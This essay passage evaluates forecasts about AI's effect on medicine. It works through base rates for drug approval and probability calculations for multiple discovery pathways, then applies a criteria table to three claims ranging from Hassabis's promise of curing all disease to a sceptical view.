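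In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reported forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. But many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because they thought people kept dying mainly from poverty and inadequate health systems. A claim that AI will find better drugs for these diseases doesn't address those causes.

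### Starting from the record

Experts in such panels do not reliably beat very simple rules. In a 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical member's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

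These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Transformative AI might be neither, so the result doesn't prove that following the trend will work as well again. Even so, the result means a forecaster who departs from the trend should give a reason.

In the tournament's largest errors, forecasters underestimated what AI could do and greatly overestimated how fast an industry would build expensive new equipment. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The specialists also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was about 10,000. These are only a handful of questions, but a forecast that AI will improve health depends on both kinds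 of progress.

Choosing a base rate takes some care. AIAIAI.FYI repeats the FDA's estimate that 25–30% of drugs move on from phase III, about half the 57.8% that the American trade group counted. The choice matters a great deal for rentosertib. With the trade group's figure, its base rate for approval was 52%, but with the middle of the FDA's range it is

0.275 × 0.906 = 25%

The trade group's figure is the better starting point because it comes from a count of programmes over a stated decade, while the FDA's comes from a general guide for patients. A forecaster who wrote only "the base rate" would hide the twofold difference between the two figures.

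After choosing a starting point, the forecaster can adjust it. M72 prevented 49.7% of cases in its earlier trial, but only 39 people fell ill, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 74%. The Metaculus forecasters began with 49.7% and lowered it to 45.2% for the phase III trial, mainly because companies take forward only candidates with promising results, and some of those results were due to luck.

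### Several pathways to one result

A benefit can arrive by more than one route. If two separate pathways each have a 33% chance, and the success of one has no bearing on the other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.33)² = 55%

The gain is smaller if the pathways share steps. Suppose that two of the five steps are the same in both. Those two have a 64% chance of succeeding together, and the remaining three have a 51% chance in each pathway, so the total is

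0.8² × [1 − (1 − 0.8³)²] = 49%

The effect grows as people add pathways:

| Steps in common | One pathway | Two pathways | Ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 55% | 98% |
| Two of the five | 33% | 49% | 64% |
| Four of the five | 33% | 39% | 41% |

Adding alternative pathways cannot raise the total chance of success above the chance of all their shared steps succeeding. If two shared steps have a 64% chance of both succeeding, the total cannot exceed 64%, whether there are ten pathways or a thousand.

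Medical pathways share many steps. AI might design a pill, an antibody and a gene therapy for the same disease, but all three would need trial patients, regulatory approval and somebody to pay for them. A route that shares fewer of these steps adds more support to the claim that AI will help. For example, some of the forecasters who considered tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria thought that AI could reduce deaths by reducing poverty, even if no new drug passed a trial.

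Counting rival pathways also shows how much of a benefit comes from AI. The experts expected annual deaths from those three diseases to fall by 2 million by 2050 with rapid AI progress, and by 850,000 with slow progress. Only the difference, 1.15 million fewer deaths a year, can count as a benefit of faster AI.

Lists of the pathways by which a general-purpose technology will bring benefits tend to be incomplete. The people who sold electric motors to factories promised to save coal and overlooked the larger gain in output. When physicists built the first laser in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem, but lasers now read barcodes, carry internet traffic and repair eyes. Demis Hassabis thinks about medicine in a similar way. In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he described Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off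 that works on drug discovery, as an attempt to build technology that cures "hundreds of diseases", not "any one particular drug or one particular disease". Someone who gave credit only for named uses would have undervalued the laser and might be undervaluing Isomorphic.

The named pathways give a minimum for the total benefit of a technology like AI, and the lack of a named use is weak evidence that none exists. But this doesn't show that any particular benefit will arrive by a particular year. People also remember lasers because so many uses turned up. Hydrogen fuel cells once had much of the same potential, but few people mention them when arguing that good uses always appear.

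We can relax the criteria in two ways to allow for this. One is to accept predictions of breadth that don't name each use, such as Kahn and Wiener's 1967 prediction of multiple uses for lasers, one of the best-rated forecasts on their list. A comparable claim about AI might be that by 2035 randomised trials will have shown that it improves patients' health in at least ten diseases. Anyone could check this claim even though it doesn't name the diseases.

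Forecasters can also leave explicit room for routes that nobody has named. If the known pathways have a 55% chance, and an unknown one would succeed in 20% of the cases where they fail, the total is

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 64%

The 20% should be based on a record of how often past benefits arrived by unexpected routes. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record, so for now the figure is a guess, and forecasters should label it that way. A new drug found by an unknown route would still have to go through the same trials and approvals as one found by a known route.

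### Three claims side by side

The table applies the criteria to real claims. Its broad promise is Hassabis's 2025 hope that AI may help cure all disease within a decade or so. Its specific forecast is the expert panel's prediction that AI-discovered drugs will make up 25% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040.

The sceptical forecast in the table is that biology is too complex for AI to matter much. On their podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen discussed a similar remark by the biologist Claus Wilke, "We still can't predict much of anything in biology". The forecast goes further than Wilke's remark, which describes the present.

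| Criterion | AI helps to cure all disease by about 2035 | AI-discovered drugs reach 25% of sales in 2040 | Biology is too complex for AI to matter much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result and date | Partly: a rough date, but "help" is vague | Yes, apart from the disputed label | No |
| Named steps | Partly: detailed as far as the drug molecule | Partly: forecasters gave different steps | No |
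| Evidence for each step | For protein shapes, but little for later steps | Some: success in phase III, no approval yet | Some, but breast screening is evidence against it |
| Bottleneck | Not addressed | Yes: forecasters discussed approval times | Partly: names complexity, but not what it slows |
| Adopters | Not named | Yes: sales measure adoption directly | Not discussed |
| Base rate or trend | None | Partly: approval times and early trial results | None stated, though one exists |
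| Rival pathways | Many, but most share the same trials | Partly: a few very popular drugs, or many small ones | Ignored |
| Early observation | None stated | Yes: the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 | None stated |

#### The broad promise

Hassabis's more recent wording is harder to test. In an August 2026 message to Google's staff, which *Cure all disease* (2026) quotes, he wrote that AI should "help finally cure diseases like cancer". That sentence sets no deadline, and "help" could cover any drug whose developers used AI software.

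Working back from its date at least makes the 2025 version checkable. In April 2026 OpenAI put the average time to complete clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. At that pace, a cure ready by the end of 2035 has to enter trials by mid-2028. If AI halved the length of trials, the deadline would move to early 2032. By then, candidate cures for thousands of diseases with no approved treatment would need to be in human trials.

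Companies aren't preparing for anything like that. An industry survey reported in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggested that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. According to Fortune, Isomorphic hoped to move its cancer drugs into clinical trials by the end of 2026. A delay of a few months would be weak evidence of what AI can do in a decade, but if trials haven't surged by 2028, the chance of curing all disease by 2035 will be very small.

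Someone who believes the promise could reply that a capable enough AI will find steps nobody can name now. Recent mathematics partly supports this reply. In 2025 some of the panel's forecasters doubted that current kinds of AI could do the creative work needed to solve the most famous open problems in mathematics. Claude has since settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. People who can't see how AI would make a discovery should therefore hesitate to call the discovery impossible.

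A computer can check a formal proof soon after someone writes it, but researchers have to give a drug to patients and wait to learn whether it works. The criteria can allow "AI finds a treatment" as a placeholder, as long as the forecaster labels it and gives it a probability, but the later steps should still meet the criteria in full. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, the total is 33%. If AI were certain to complete the first three, the total would rise only to 64%. To raise it further, AI would also have to change the last two steps, for example by simulating patients so well that regulators no longer asked for large trials. That is possible, but it is a claim about regulators as well as AI, and it needs its own evidence.

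#### The specific forecast

The panel's forecast meets the most criteria and includes reasons on both sides. Optimists expected AI to become a standard tool for discovering drugs by 2040. Pessimists pointed to slow approvals and to early AI-designed drugs that did well in phase I trials but were only average in phase II.

The 25% figure is the middle of a wide range, so quoting it alone overstates how much the experts know. A quarter of the experts gave central forecasts of 10% or less, and a quarter gave 50% or more. The superforecasters' central forecast was 45%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

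The forecast can be checked soon. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in March 2027, and AJMC (2026) reported that more than 90% of the patients who responded to the drug kept the benefit through week 60. If the FDA approves it, this one drug could largely determine the 2027 figure. But it would add nothing if the forecast's scorers decided that physics simulations don't count as AI, so the 2027 result may depend more on how they define AI than on what the technology achieves. The later figures will be more useful. If the share grew at a constant percentage rate from 5% in 2030 to 25% in 2040, it would be about 11% in 2035.

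The forecast's larger weakness, which a simple count of criteria would miss, is that it measures sales. A drug can sell well without improving on existing treatments. If every company used AI for discovery, the share could approach 100% while patients were no healthier. The forecast is therefore a good test of whether AI changes the drug industry but a poor test of whether patients benefit. The panel's forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria are closer to what people care about, although many things besides AI also affect those deaths.

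#### The sceptical claim

As it stands, the sceptical claim does worst of the three. "Matter much" has no measure or date, and the claim cites biology's complexity without identifying a step that would fail. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more breast cancers with AI, which did not require understanding all of biology.

A sceptic can build a better case from Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, which names specific obstacles. For example, researchers want to watch a tumour become resistant to a drug, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows them only one moment. Cells in a dish survive longer, but they leave out the rest of the body. An AI can't learn how a tumour changes from measurements that nobody has made. The article also says that AI already makes drugs easier to design, so it supports the claim that progress will be slow much better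 than the claim that AI won't matter.

A trend also supports the sceptics' view. OpenAI notes that the cost of developing a drug has doubled roughly every nine years. Computers and laboratory tools improved enormously over the same period without making drug development cheaper. This is a reasonable place to start when judging claims about AI, though it doesn't prove that AI will also fail to lower the cost.

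Together, these points could support the claim that AI-discovered drugs will make up less than 10% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040, because researchers will still be waiting for the measurements that would show which targets matter. That claim has a result, a date and a cause, and it uses the same measure as the optimists' forecast, so the same sales figures would test both. The first real test would come in 2030, for which the most cautious quarter of the experts expected a share of about 2% or less and the most optimistic quarter expected at least 10%.
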